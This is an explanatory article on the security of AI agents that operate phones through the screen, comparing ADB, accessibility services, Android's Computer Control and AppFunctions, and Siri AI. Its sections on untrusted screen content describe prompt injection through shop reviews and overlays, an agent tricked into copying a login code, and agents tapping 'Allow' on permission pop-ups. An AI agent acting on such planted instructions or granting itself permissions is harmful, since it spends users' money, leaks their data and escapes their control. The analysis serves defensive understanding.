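# Security and privacy of AI agents that operate a phone through its screen

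## What is a screen-driven phone agent, and why was it said to be safer?

A screen-driven phone agent is an AI program that operates a phone's apps roughly as a person would. It takes a screenshot, uses an AI model to choose the next action, and sends the phone a tap, a swipe or some text. Apps need no changes because the agent uses the same buttons and text fields as a person. Voice assistants have traditionally used function calls instead. They send an app or the operating system a structured request, such as "order item X", and get back data in a defined format, without using the screen.

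Both designs now run on ordinary phones, sometimes within one product. Singh (2026) reports in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* that Google's assistant Gemini works with some apps through background connectors and with others by tapping and scrolling. In Singh's test, Gemini repeated a weeks-old coffee order in the food-delivery app Zomato, with some back-and-forth, and left the payment to Singh.

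A phone gives access to its owner's bank account, messages and photos, so software that can press any button on it is a security worry. Yet AppAgent, one of the first such agents, was presented as safer because it works through the screen. How plausible this claim is depends on what the agent does at each step.

### One order of tea

Suppose a user asks the agent to order a large jasmine tea for pickup at the shop nearest the office. The steps below follow the workflow that *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes for agents that run on a computer connected to the phone. Other agents run their components in different places but repeat much the same steps.

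1. The agent stores the request, which will accompany every later query to the model.
2. It asks the phone for a screenshot. The first one shows the home screen, with the tea shop's icon somewhere on it.
3. It draws numbered labels on the things one can press, then sends the labelled picture, the request and a list of past actions to a vision-language model (a model that takes images as well as text), often one in the cloud.
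4. The model returns a single action in a fixed format, such as "tap element 3".
5. The agent converts that into a command the phone accepts, usually a touch at certain coordinates, and the phone carries it out.
6. The tea app opens, the agent takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats for the menu, the tea, the size, the branch and the basket.
7. The loop ends when the model reports that the task is complete, when an error stops it, or when the agent reaches its limit on steps.

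The screen-driven agents that Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* needed between 15 and 19 steps per task on average on AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 phone tasks. According to *PriMobiBench* (2026), most current agents rely mainly on screenshots, and they keep capturing them throughout a task, so a tea order can easily produce a dozen.

*Controlling Android with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 150 lines of Python* (Schmid, 2026) includes a log of the model playing the word game Wordle on a simulated Android phone. In one step, a tutorial pop-up covered the game, and the model returned a click at x=884, y=190, stating that it intended to close the pop-up. Schmid's script converted these coordinates from a grid of about 1,000 units a side to the 1080-by-1920 screen, which put the touch about 955 pixels across and 365 down. An agent would close a tea app's loyalty-card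 offer in the same way. The command sent to the phone contains only a position, so if something else has appeared there by the time the touch lands, the touch goes to that instead.

An assistant could do the same errand in a single exchange by calling a function. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* describes Android's version, in which an app's developer declares functions that an assistant may use. A to-do app might offer one that takes a title, a time and a place and returns the task it created. The tea shop would have to build such a function first, and many shops won't have done so, which is why tapping has practical appeal.

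### AppAgent and its one sentence on security

The safety claim comes from *AppAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Its agent ran on GPT-4, which had recently become able to process images. At each step, the agent received a screenshot and an XML file, a structured list of the interactive elements on the screen. It could tap, long press, swipe, enter text, go back and exit. Before doing real tasks, it learned how each app worked by trial and error or by watching a person's demonstration, and compiled notes on what the buttons did.

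The paper contrasts this approach with that of assistants like Siri, which "operate through system back-end access and function calls". It says that an agent without such access can work with any app and cope when an app's interface changes. It also says that the approach "enhances security and privacy, as the agent does not require deep system integration". The conclusion lists security among the benefits again, without further argument.

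The experiments measured the agent's performance rather than its safety. They covered 45 tasks in nine apps, including Gmail, Telegram and Google Maps, and recorded how often the agent succeeded, how close it got when it failed, and how many steps it took. GPT-4 succeeded 2.2% of the time with the raw action interface, which required exact screen coordinates, and 48.9% when it could name numbered elements. Notes from the agent's own exploration raised the success rate to 73.3%, notes from demonstrations to 84.4%, and handwritten notes to 95.6%. For a tenth app, the photo editor Lightroom, people ranked the edited pictures.

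These tests did not include an attacker, count the private details in the screenshots, or compare the agent with a function-calling assistant. That is reasonable for a paper testing whether an agent could operate a phone through its screen, but it leaves the security claim untested. High success rates don't establish security either. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) points out that an agent can order food correctly and still give the user's contact details to a recipient that doesn't need them. According to *CAPED* (2026), which proposes limiting what screenshots release, early work on these agents largely assumed that the model could be shown the full screen.

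*AppAgent v2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from an overlapping team, was more cautious. It states that automated processes can lead to privacy breaches, and it adds a safety check. When the next step involves a password, a payment or something similarly private, the agent hands control to the user and resumes once the user types "finish". The second version is no more deeply integrated into the system than the first, so the team evidently saw a risk that exists even without system integration.

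### The best case for the claim

There is a decent argument that a screen-driven agent is safer, and it starts from the way phones keep apps apart. Android runs each app in an app sandbox, under its own user ID and in its own process. Google's *Application Sandbox* gives the basic guarantee that one app can't read another's data, or dial the phone without permission. A permission is a right that the user or the system grants to an app, such as the right to use the location or read the contacts. The sandbox and a short list of permissions limit the damage a malicious or badly written app can do.

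An assistant with deep system integration is a large exception to this arrangement. It needs to reach into many apps, so it has rights that no ordinary app has, and a flaw in it could expose all those apps at once. This conflicts with the principle of least privilege, which says that a program should have only the rights its job requires. Ordering tea, for example, doesn't require access to every app on the phone. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) counts this principle among the oldest and most widely endorsed in security design.

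A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can feed it data or influence what it does. Each privileged interface enlarges the attack surface. One example is Android's app functions, which Google's developer reference, *android.app.appfunctions*, reserves for "trusted, system-privileged applications". An agent that only taps the screen doesn't need apps to add such an interface, so it avoids the bugs that interface might contain.

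The argument also applies to data. On this view, a screen-driven agent gets only what a person holding the phone could see. One of the example functions in Google's overview searches the user's email and returns a list of matching summaries, which could draw on years of messages. A tapping agent has to open the mail app, get past any lock the app has, and read what comes up. The app's maker chooses what that page shows, which is often less than the app stores (the last four digits of a card, for example). This is probably the most attractive part of the case, but it did not quite fit AppAgent even in 2023, because the XML file contained internal element names that users don't see. Zhang, Xie and colleagues point out that screenshots also include text too faint for people to notice and pixels hidden behind the display's rounded corners.

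The user can also supervise a screen-driven agent, because its taps happen on a display, whereas a function call runs out of sight. Singh could follow Gemini's progress in a small window and stop it at any point, but watched mostly for the novelty. Supervision protects only a user who is looking, and people hand over errands so that they can do something else in the meantime.

Other writers have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same contrast. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) argues that function calls are easier to secure because a developer can put authentication, access rules and rate limits on each function separately. A screen lacks these separate controls because it was made for people, and an agent may accidentally press a button that deletes something. InfoQ (2026) argues that Android's app functions also improve privacy because they run on the device. But if the assistant's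 model runs in the cloud, the function's result may still be sent there.

### What the screen adds

The attack-surface argument is incomplete because a tapping agent does without some interfaces but gains another, the screen. Whatever the screen shows, such as a shop page, becomes input to a program that can act. Much of that input comes from strangers, through customer reviews, advertisements and notifications.

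This opens the way to prompt injection, in which an AI model follows instructions in content it should treat only as data. A review under the jasmine tea might say that all orders must include a gift card, and the model might add one. Agents in real use constantly encounter such untrusted third-party content, as *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025) observes, and the consequences of being misled can be irreversible. The documentation for Google's model service for building screen-driven agents, *Computer use*, describes an optional scan of screenshots for hidden instructions, which suggests that the company takes the problem seriously.

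Other apps on the phone can also change what the agent perceives. An overlay is a window that one app draws on top of another. Floating chat bubbles are a harmless example, but a malicious app could use an overlay to show the agent text that the tea shop never wrote. Some agents read the accessibility tree, alone or together with the screenshot. The tree is a structured text description of the screen that Android provides for accessibility services, which help people with disabilities use their phones. It can differ from what the user sees, so an agent that relies on it may act on something the user cannot notice.

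The resulting failure is known as the confused deputy problem, in which a program is tricked into using its own legitimate authority on behalf of a party that lacks it. For example, a malicious app with no right to read the user's messages could still obtain a login code by getting the agent to open them and copy it out. The sandbox would still be working as designed, because the app never crossed the boundary itself and the agent was allowed to. Permissions have a similar weakness, because Android often asks for them through a pop-up and the agent can tap "Allow". Tests of agents have mostly treated these pop-ups as obstacles to completing the task, according to *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently*.

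### Two questions in one

How much harm a confused agent can do depends on its authority. The AppAgent sentence conflates how an agent acts (through the screen or by function call) with what privilege it holds (that of an ordinary app, a debugging tool, or part of the system). Siri differs from AppAgent in both respects, so comparing them can't show which difference matters for security.

An agent's privilege varies independently of whether it acts through the screen or through function calls and commands. In *From Assistants to Adversaries*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyzed nine phone agents, sorted them largely by privilege, and found screen-driven agents at every level. Phone makers' own assistants, such as Honor's YOYO, can send touches through low-level system interfaces. AutoGLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, is an ordinary app that taps through an accessibility service.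 AppAgent controls the phone from a computer through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a tool for developers. Function calls and commands also occur at every level, although an ordinary app has very little access to them. Google lets an app call the functions it has declared itself, but reserves other apps' functions for authorized system assistants.

| Privilege | Acts through the screen | Acts by function call or command |
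|---|---|---|
| Ordinary app | AutoGLM tapping in other apps through an accessibility service | An app calling its own declared functions |
| Debugging tool | AppAgent tapping through ADB | The coding agent Claude Code deleting a file with ADB commands |
| Part of the system | Gemini filling a grocery basket on a Pixel 10 | Gemini creating a task through a to-do app's declared function |

The AppAgent paper in effect compared the middle cell on the left with the bottom cell on the right. Gemini's tapping on a Pixel is no safer than its function calls if the danger comes from privilege. If the danger comes from reading untrusted screens, every agent in the left-hand column faces it, including AppAgent.

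The middle row is a problem for the original claim. Gu and colleagues gave coding agents ADB and no view of the screen. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model, completed 71.8% of the AndroidWorld tasks, against 69.3% for the best screen-driven agent they ran themselves. In one example, deleting a video took three commands instead of seven steps on the screen. They also note that ADB can reach notification logs, battery history and background processes that never appear on any display. AppAgent also used ADB, so it was limited to what a person could see and press only because Tencent's researchers wrote their program that way. The access they had to switch on for it went much further.

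## What access must an outside agent be given before it can see and tap?

Android's INJECT_EVENTS permission would suit a screen-driven agent well because it lets a program send touches and keystrokes to any app, but Android reserves it for system software. A third-party agent, meaning one whose maker built neither the phone nor its operating system, must use features that Google designed for other purposes. AppAgent used ADB. The other options are the accessibility service, screen capture and notification access, and an agent may combine several of them.

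### ADB: a developer's tool on an ordinary phone

Google built ADB to let developers test their apps from a computer. To allow this access, the user opens a hidden developer menu on the phone, enables USB debugging, plugs in the computer and accepts a prompt to trust it. Wireless debugging gives the same access over Wi-Fi once the phone and computer are paired. All five open-source agents that Zhang and colleagues attacked in *(A)I Sees What You Don't* rely on ADB.

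The connection covers the whole phone. The computer can capture the screen and send taps and text to any app, which is all the tea order requires. It can also install apps, change settings and grant an app permissions without the usual pop-up. On an ordinary phone, Android's sandbox still stops the computer from opening another app's private files directly, but the computer can open the app and read its pages as the user would.

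The access also continues after the task ends. USB debugging stays on until someone turns it off, and a computer the user has chosen to always trust can reconnect without a new prompt. By default, recent versions of Android revoke this permission after seven days without a connection, but an agent in regular use would never reach that limit. Zhang and colleagues object that these agents turn a developer-only interface into a persistent opening for attackers. A developer can test on a spare phone with nothing valuable on it, but someone who wants help with errands needs the agent on the phone that has their shopping and banking apps.

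### The accessibility service: one switch for every app

With the accessibility service, an agent can run on the phone without a separate computer. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* lists screen readers, Braille systems and switch or voice controls among the tools the service is meant for. The service's access is deliberately broad because these tools have to work in every app. A blind customer, for example, couldn't use a banking app if the screen reader didn't work in it.

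The user grants this access with a switch in the phone's settings, after a warning. Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* explains that the app can then view the screen, observe what the user does and perform gestures. Since Android 11 it can also take screenshots, so this one grant lets an agent both see and tap. A developer can limit the agent to certain apps, but the settings page doesn't give the user that choice. Access stays on until the user switches it off, even after the agent finishes a task or the phone restarts.

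Criminals also want this access. In a submission to the European Commission, Apple (2026) describes SharkBot, a banking trojan (malware that poses as a useful app) that the security firm NCC Group reported in 2022. SharkBot used the accessibility interface to read other apps and intercept the codes that protect logins, then filled in the fields of genuine banking apps to start fraudulent transfers. Apple was arguing against a plan to open Android to outside assistants, so it had reason to choose alarming examples, but this one rests on NCC Group's analysis. heise's *Android 17* names two more malware families, Anatsa and Copybara, that often abuse the interface to steal logins.

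Apple also cites *Cloak and Dagger*, a 2017 demonstration by Yanick Fratantonio and colleagues that combined accessibility access with the permission to draw overlays. Together, these permissions let an attacker change what the user saw and capture what the user typed, with no sign that anything was wrong.

SharkBot and a phone agent work in much the same way. Each reads the page, finds the right field, fills it in and presses the button. SharkBot does this for a thief, but nothing in the permission distinguishes the two. The malware record shows what an attacker could do after taking control of an agent, though not that a well-meant agent will steal anything. People who get used to granting agents this access will also probably be easier to fool with a trojan that poses as one.

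Google's response is partly to monitor apps after they get accessibility access. According to Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026), Android will warn users about apps that use this access to keep imperceptible content on the screen, which could trick someone into pressing the wrong thing. Android 17 also adds real-time monitoring for known patterns of abuse. The protections are due in the second half of 2026.

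### Screen capture and notifications: partial access

Screen capture lets an app see the display but not tap it, so an agent that used it would still need ADB or the accessibility service to act. Android provides it for screen recording, casting to a television and sharing in video calls. Recent versions ask the user to approve every session, usually with a choice between one app and the whole screen, and the access ends with the session.

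Seeing the screen can be valuable to an attacker even without the ability to tap. Apple cites Vultur, a banking trojan that recorded victims' screens in real time so that its operators could watch everything they typed and viewed. *Android 17 is here* (McCullough, 2026) describes screen-capture permissions as broad and sensitive, and introduces a system color picker that lets an app learn the color of a single pixel without them. A similarly narrow substitute is harder to find for an agent, which has to read a page to know where to tap.

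Notification access exists largely for smartwatches and similar devices, which repeat the phone's alerts. The user turns it on in settings, and it then stays on and covers notifications from every app. An app with this access can read and dismiss notifications and press the buttons on them, including quick replies to messages. An agent could use it to learn from an alert that tea is ready, but not to navigate a menu.

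Private messages and login codes also arrive as notifications, so recent Android versions hide the codes from most apps that have this access. According to Help Net Security's *What's new in Android 17?*, Android 17 also makes most apps wait three hours before reading a text that contains a one-time code, although default messaging apps, digital assistants and companion-device apps are exempt. The delay probably wouldn't stop a screen-driven agent, which can open the messaging app and read the code off the display.

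### Google Play's rule against autonomous agents

Since 28 January 2026, Google Play, Android's main app store, has explicitly barred apps from using the accessibility interface to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions", which rules out agents. Fixed scripts are still allowed if a person has defined them in advance and their purpose is narrow and clear. A script could presumably open the tea shop's app at nine each morning and press "reorder", but an app could not read the menu and work out for itself where to tap.

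Google's *Preview* of the policy presents the change as clarifying existing rules. Its stated reasons are that autonomous apps can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge or consent.

Genuine accessibility tools are exempt and may act autonomously as long as this serves their core purpose of helping people with disabilities. Google interprets that purpose strictly, so a voice-activated assistant for the general public doesn't qualify, even if it sometimes helps people with motor impairments. Google's list of apps that are not accessibility tools includes assistants, automation tools, password managers, and antivirus software. Such apps may still use the interface for narrower jobs, but they must explain the use in a separate notice, get the user's consent, and send Google a declaration with a video of the notice.

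An agent for blind users could therefore do what Google forbids a general assistant to do. There is a good case for this exemption, because a blind person may otherwise be unable to use the app at all. But the exemption depends on whom the agent serves, and prompt injection could mislead either kind of agent.

The rule also has limits as a security measure. It covers only apps on Google Play, but Android users can install apps from elsewhere, and an agent that runs on a computer and uses ADB doesn't need to be in the store. It is also unclear how strictly Google enforces the rule. heise reports that Google threatened in 2017 to remove apps that misused the interface but does not seem to have done so.

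### Advanced Protection Mode

Android itself can enforce a stricter version of the rule, but only for users who turn on Advanced Protection Mode. This setting, introduced with Android 16, gives up some convenience for stronger defenses. According to The Hacker News, its restrictions include blocking apps from unknown sources, limiting data connections over USB and requiring Google's malware scanning. In Android 17, it also stops any app without the accessibility-tool label from using the accessibility interface.

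Android Authority tested this on a Pixel 9a running the second beta of Android 17, using dynamicSpot, an app that needs accessibility access to show floating pop-ups. With the mode on, the phone refused to grant that access. A Pixel 10 Pro running the stable version of Android 16 still allowed it with the mode on. If an app without the label already has the permission, Android 17 revokes it automatically. However, heise found that users could get around the refusal by turning off the whole mode from the warning window.

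The final version of Android 17, which Google released for most supported Pixel phones on 16 June 2026, includes the restriction. Google and Help Net Security's report on the rollout both list it among the changes. With the mode off, a user can still give accessibility access to an agent that has no label.

Developers apply the label themselves in the app's files, so falsely labeling an app is an obvious way around the block. However, Google Play reviews these claims, and the mode doesn't allow new apps from unknown sources, so a malicious developer would have to get the false label past Google's review.

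### What an outside app can do on an iPhone

iOS gives an outside agent much less to borrow. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* states that a third-party app can reach information beyond its own only through services that the system explicitly provides. Some of those services are useful to an assistant. With the user's permission, an app can read contacts, calendars, reminders and photos. But Apple's list of such permissions has screen recording and input monitoring only for the Mac.

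An iPhone user can start a screen broadcast by hand, for example to share the display in a video call. The receiving app gets the screen image but can't tap. According to Apple, iOS also has no interface that lets one app draw over another, which rules out the overlays that trojans use on Android. Apple's testing tools can operate an iPhone from a Mac, but like ADB they are for developers, and an App Store app can't use them to control other apps.

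Function calls between apps go through Apple as well. Developers can describe their apps' actions as "app intents", which Siri and Apple's automation app, Shortcuts, can then carry out. In a question session at Apple's 2026 developer conference, a developer noted that no interface lets one app invoke another's intents, and asked whether an app could coordinate other apps itself (Apple, 2026). Apple's engineers described a new system orchestrator that acts across many apps, and stressed that the content an app indexes is available only to the system. They also mentioned a way for developers to choose what data their apps export to others, but offered no way for an outside assistant to replace the orchestrator.

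An outside assistant on an iPhone can work in its own app, read what the user allows and offer its own actions to Siri, but it can't open another app, such as a tea shop's, and press the buttons.

### Do these rules protect users or Google's assistant?

Gemini can carry out tasks in other apps without accessibility access. It uses Computer Control, an Android framework that lets a preinstalled assistant operate chosen apps in a separate virtual window. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), only Google's own services can currently use this framework. Google has also barred its rivals from another, inferior way of operating apps.

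The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says Google and Apple control more than 99% of handsets in the EU. It warns that Gemini and Siri will be the only assistants available unless regulators force the two companies to open their systems.

The Commission largely accepted the objection. On 16 July 2026 it used the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms, to order Google to open 11 Android features, including screen automation, to competing AI services. Google must comply in Android 18, and no later than 1 August 2027 for almost all measures.

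Google replies that outside assistants can already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers help vet them. It argues in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that the decision would give outside apps powerful permissions without this vetting.

In its response to the Commission's draft, Apple argues that an app that can operate all the others removes the protection of the sandbox. Apple also doubts that a consent screen can solve the problem, because users can't foresee what an app will do with constant access to the screen and the ability to act. It proposes that outside assistants send their requests to a trusted agent inside the operating system, which would limit the data they receive and check their actions. This would leave outside assistants without direct access, but it would also make every rival dependent on the platform owner's agent, and much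 of the objection is to that dependence.

The final decision partly accommodates the security argument. Google may require certification before an assistant can use five of the most sensitive features, including screen automation, and independent bodies will certify apps alongside Google. An analysis in Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because it lets Google judge competitors by vague standards, such as whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The analysis adds that the Commission refused Apple similar discretion in an earlier case.

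Google has appealed, saying the decisions would weaken "vital security protections on Android" (Hindustan Times, *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*). Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) cites reports that Google asked the court to suspend only a separate order on sharing search data, so the Android deadlines appear to stand for now.

Malware's record of abusing the accessibility interface is a good reason to keep agents off it, but a much weaker reason to reserve a narrower interface for one company. The accessibility interface gives an agent far more access than it needs for a task like ordering tea. Whether outsiders can use the narrower interface safely will depend heavily on the certification terms, which Google doesn't have to publish in final form until May 2027.

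Until Android 18 arrives, outside agents are mostly limited to the routes below. Of these, ADB, which AppAgent used, gives an agent the most power over the phone.

| Route | Original purpose | How the user grants it | What it allows | Reach | After the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADB | Testing apps from a computer | Developer menu, then a prompt to trust the computer | Capture the screen, tap, type, install apps, change settings | Whole phone | Stays on until the user turns it off |
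| Accessibility service | Helping people with disabilities use their phones | Switch in settings; Advanced Protection Mode blocks apps without the accessibility-tool label | Read the screen, tap, type | Whole phone, unless the developer limits it | Stays on until the user turns it off |
| Android screen capture | Recording, casting or sharing the display | Prompt for each session | See the display | One app or the whole screen | Ends with the session |
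| Notification access | Repeating alerts on watches and other devices | Switch in settings | Read and dismiss notifications, press their buttons | Notifications from all apps | Stays on until the user turns it off |
| iPhone screen broadcast | Sharing or streaming the display | User starts it by hand | See the display | Whole screen | Ends with the session |

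## How do assistants built into the phone's system reach apps, and what limits them?

The maker of a phone or its operating system can preinstall an assistant, give it permissions that ordinary apps can't obtain, and build a dedicated way for it to use other companies' apps, so it doesn't have to rely on a feature meant for something else. Android now has two such methods, and Gemini uses both. AppFunctions lets the assistant call functions that an app's developer has written, while Computer Control lets it operate the app's screen. Apple's new Siri AI can read the screen but acts through function calls.

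### What the assistant sends and what comes back

Android indexes each function that an app declares, along with the inputs it needs and the type of result it returns, so that an assistant can search for one that fits the user's request. The assistant then sends the function's name and inputs to the app, whose own code carries out the request. In Google's sample code, a to-do app returns an error if the request contains neither a title nor content.

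A function call can also return personal data. Android Developers, Google's site for app makers, gives an example from Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones. A user asks Gemini for pictures of their cat, Gemini calls a function in the Samsung Gallery app, and the photos appear inside Gemini, ready to send to a friend.

Android checks each call from an assistant before it reaches the app. In March 2026 a developer who writes as utzcoz traced these checks through Android's published source code. The system confirms which app is calling, applies any policy set by an employer, and checks that the caller has access to the target app and that the function is switched on. It then logs the call and keeps the entry for seven days. The entry includes the assistant, the app, the time and the duration, and can record whether the user asked for the action directly or scheduled it. Users can allow or refuse each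 assistant's access to each app, but the system can also grant access in advance.

The main safeguard is that the assistant receives only what the function returns. A tea shop could let an assistant repeat the last order without letting it read the customer's saved addresses. But some useful functions are broad by nature, and an assistant can combine several. Google's overview gives the example of finding a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and adding the ingredients to a shopping list. The shopping app receives only the ingredients, while the assistant also receives what the email search returned. An assistant that coordinates many apps will therefore learn more than any one of them.

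According to Google's developer reference, starting with the Android release codenamed Cinnamon Bun, an app can no longer see which assistant is calling it. Google wants an app's functions to behave the same way for every caller, which probably makes them more reliable. But a developer who trusts one assistant and not another can't treat them differently, and has to rely on Android to admit only trustworthy ones.

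Google calls Gemini's function-call links Connected Apps. Some of these apps run on the phone, and others are online services. Google's examples include Gmail, Spotify, WhatsApp and Samsung Gallery. *Now you can connect even more of your favorite apps and services* (Lowe, 2026) announced additions such as Ticketmaster and, in the UK, the restaurant-booking service OpenTable. As of May 2026, Google was still testing Gemini's use of AppFunctions privately with selected partners. Developers can now apply to a preview program, but only testers they choose can use an app's functions with Gemini until the connected app is published.

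Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists what Gemini and Connected Apps exchange. The apps may give Gemini emails, files, events and photos, and Gemini may share information from the user's chats, device and location with them. Disconnecting an app does not delete what Gemini has already saved from it. Google deletes saved activity after 18 months by default, but users can shorten this to three months.

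Apple's app intents work much like Android's app functions. Siri supplies the details an action needs, and the app's code runs and returns a result, such as a value or a sentence for Siri to speak. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* calls the requests this makes possible App Actions, and its examples include "Move my 2pm meeting to Thursday". These requests work in Apple's own apps and in outside apps whose developers have added support.

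### Computer Control, step by step

Computer Control lets an assistant use apps that don't offer it functions to call. Android Developers' *Android Computer Control* gives the example of ordering a small tea for pickup at the user's favorite cafe.

An assistant first needs ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL, a privileged permission for assistants that the phone's maker has preinstalled. utzcoz found that Android also checks the app's signing certificate against those it recognizes. A trojan like SharkBot therefore can't gain this access by guiding the user through a settings page. The check establishes who made the assistant, but it can't prevent a genuine assistant from misreading a menu or following a malicious instruction.

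The assistant then requests a session and names up to six target apps, which it will use one after another. Android allows only one active session at a time. This access is much narrower than the standing access an accessibility service gets, but the assistant chooses the apps itself and can list more than a task such as ordering tea needs.

Android itself shows the dialog asking for the user's approval, so the assistant can't skip it. In the code that utzcoz examined, the choices are "Allow", "Don't Allow" and "Always Allow", and the dialog is protected against apps that use an overlay to trick the user into pressing a button. Android Developers' guide says the dialog appears the first time the framework tries to use a target app. According to utzcoz, however, "Always Allow" gives the assistant standing approval, so later sessions start without a dialog. If released phones work this way,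 a user who chooses "Always Allow" for a tea order may also be approving sessions with apps they weren't thinking about.

**The virtual display.** Once the user agrees, Android opens the target apps on a separate virtual display, much as it does when a phone casts an app to a television, and the user can keep using the main screen. The assistant takes screenshots of the virtual display and sends it taps, swipes and text. The touches go to the session's own virtual touchscreen, whereas the INJECT_EVENTS permission would let the assistant send them to any app. A private message appearing on the main screen should also stay out of the screenshots.

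How well this contains the assistant depends partly on a setting the user doesn't see. The setting matters when one app opens another, as a tea app might do to show a map or a payment page. utzcoz found a strict mode, which blocks anything outside the list of target apps, and an older mode, which allows nearly everything. Both block Android's permission controller, the component behind permission pop-ups, so the assistant can't tap "Allow" to give an app new rights. Agents that use ADB or the accessibility service leave this gap open.

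Android limits the session to certain apps, but it can't confine the assistant to its task within them. Each app runs with the user's existing account and data, so an assistant sent to buy tea could also open the order history or the saved addresses. That may be acceptable in a tea shop's app, but in an email app the same permission would let the assistant read years of correspondence.

The assistant also has to know when a page has finished changing. In the March code, Android reports that the display is stable after a fixed wait: 2 seconds after a tap, 2.5 after a swipe and 3 after opening an app. It doesn't check the picture, so a slow page could still be loading when the assistant takes its next screenshot. The code marks this method as temporary. A task with 15 taps would include half a minute of waiting, which is one reason to prefer a function call.

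The assistant can return control to the user, for example to confirm a payment, and the user can take over at any point. utzcoz's analysis describes a live copy of the virtual display that accepts the user's touches. A session closes if the assistant's process crashes.

Computer Control requires no work from the target app's developer. Google presents this as a benefit, since an assistant can use a small shop's app at no cost to the shop. But developers also lose the control they have with AppFunctions, where they decide which actions to offer and what each one returns. The user gives permission and the assistant's maker may narrow the choice of apps, but the target app's developer has no say. The makers of the messaging app Signal are among those who object to agents accessing apps this way.

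### How Gemini chooses between functions and the screen

Gemini can operate an app through the screen only if the app is not available as a Connected App. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* explains that Gemini uses a connected app if one can do the job. If the app is available but the user hasn't connected it, Gemini offers to connect it.

This makes sense for reliability, but it's less clearly good for privacy. Someone might prefer to let Gemini operate one page of an app while they watch, without linking the app to Gemini for future requests, but Google doesn't offer that choice for apps on its connected list. The two features have separate settings, so turning off screen automation leaves Connected Apps working.

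Google's choice of apps is currently the tightest limit on Gemini's screen automation. Android Developers' announcement describes a selection of food-delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps, starting in the US and Korea. As of June 2026, Google's help page restricted the feature to adults with personal accounts on the Pixel 10 series (except in Korea) and the Galaxy S26 series. According to TecnoAndroid's *Android 17 QPR2 in rilascio* (2026), November's update brings multi-step tasks to Pixel 10 phones in Japan, the UK and India. A mistake in a grocery order is usually easy to fix, but Android's published framework doesn't limit assistants to apps like these, and Google could add more sensitive categories without any change to the apps concerned.

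Google advises against using the feature for emergencies or tasks that involve sensitive information. It also tells users they are responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases, and that its safeguards "don't guarantee protection against all risks".

### Which of Google's promises have arrived?

In May 2026, Google published *Android's Agentic Future*, a set of privacy and security commitments. It states that Gemini can reach only the apps the user allows and "not the rest of your device". Google also promised separate automation settings for specific apps later that year, and a log of assistants' activity "soon". Android Authority's *Android will soon show what AI assistants are doing on your phone* (2026) noted that Google had given no release date for the log.

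The controls for watching a task arrived first. Google's help page describes how to view a task's progress, take control and stop it. The other two commitments matter more to someone who isn't watching, but it is harder to tell how far they have progressed.

| Google's promise | What has appeared |
|---|---|
| Users can watch a task live, stop it or take over | Available in Gemini |
| Users can turn on automation for specific apps | In June 2026, one setting for all apps: "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Do not allow"; no clear sign of app-by-app switches since |
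| Android's Privacy Dashboard shows which assistants were active, and in which apps, over the last 24 hours | An empty "Agents" page in an August test version; no clear sign of the finished log since |

Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) describes the "Agents" page in a test version of Android. According to its description, the page lists agents that can access information or take actions within apps, and it seems likely to cover other companies' agents as well as Gemini. The page listed nothing when Android Authority tried it. Bonggolto (2026) reports in *Android 17 QPR2 is here* that Google released the finished version of the update on 10 November. The page's presence in a test version doesn't show that the log works, so it is too early to count the promise as kept.

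App-by-app switches would fix a weakness of the single setting, under which a user who is happy for Gemini to order tea has to either approve each session or give a general approval. The log would help less. It would show that Gemini had used the mail app, but Google hasn't said that it would show which messages were on the screen. Entries would disappear after 24 hours, whereas Android keeps its internal record of function calls for a week. For Computer Control, utzcoz found no comparable history in the March code, only a way to tell the home screen which apps an assistant is currently operating.

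### Siri AI and Apple's private cloud

Apple released Siri AI as a beta on 14 September 2026, according to iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta* (2026). It is part of iOS 27 and runs on the iPhone 15 Pro and later models. One of its main additions is onscreen awareness, which lets Siri read the text and analyze the images in whatever app is open. A user can then ask it to translate a menu without saying which menu. In an example from TechCabal's *All Apple Intelligence features you should expect in iOS 27* (2026), a user with a message about a potluck dinner on screen asks Siri what to bring, then has it add a recipe to the Notes app.

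In that example, Siri gets its information from the screen but can act through the actions Notes declares, without finding and tapping buttons. AppAgent used the screen for both reading and acting. Misreading the screen could still lead Siri to choose the wrong action or put the wrong text in a note, but Siri can't press a "Buy" button by getting the coordinates wrong. This method is limited to actions that developers have declared, so Siri can't use it to order from a tea app that hasn't declared an ordering action.

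Siri can search messages, emails, photos, files and notes through an index that Apple keeps on the phone. TechCabal reports that the search also covers some outside apps if their developers support it. This lets a user find a door code from a text without opening the conversation, but it also gives Siri access to far more than a person would see on the screen during a task such as ordering tea.

Apple restricts where users' data goes. SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data* explains that Siri handles as much as it can on the phone and sends harder requests to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for running AI models on servers. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists five requirements for the system: the servers must keep no user data after answering, enforce that rule technically, give staff no special access to a running machine,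 prevent attackers from singling out one user's requests, and let outside researchers verify the software.

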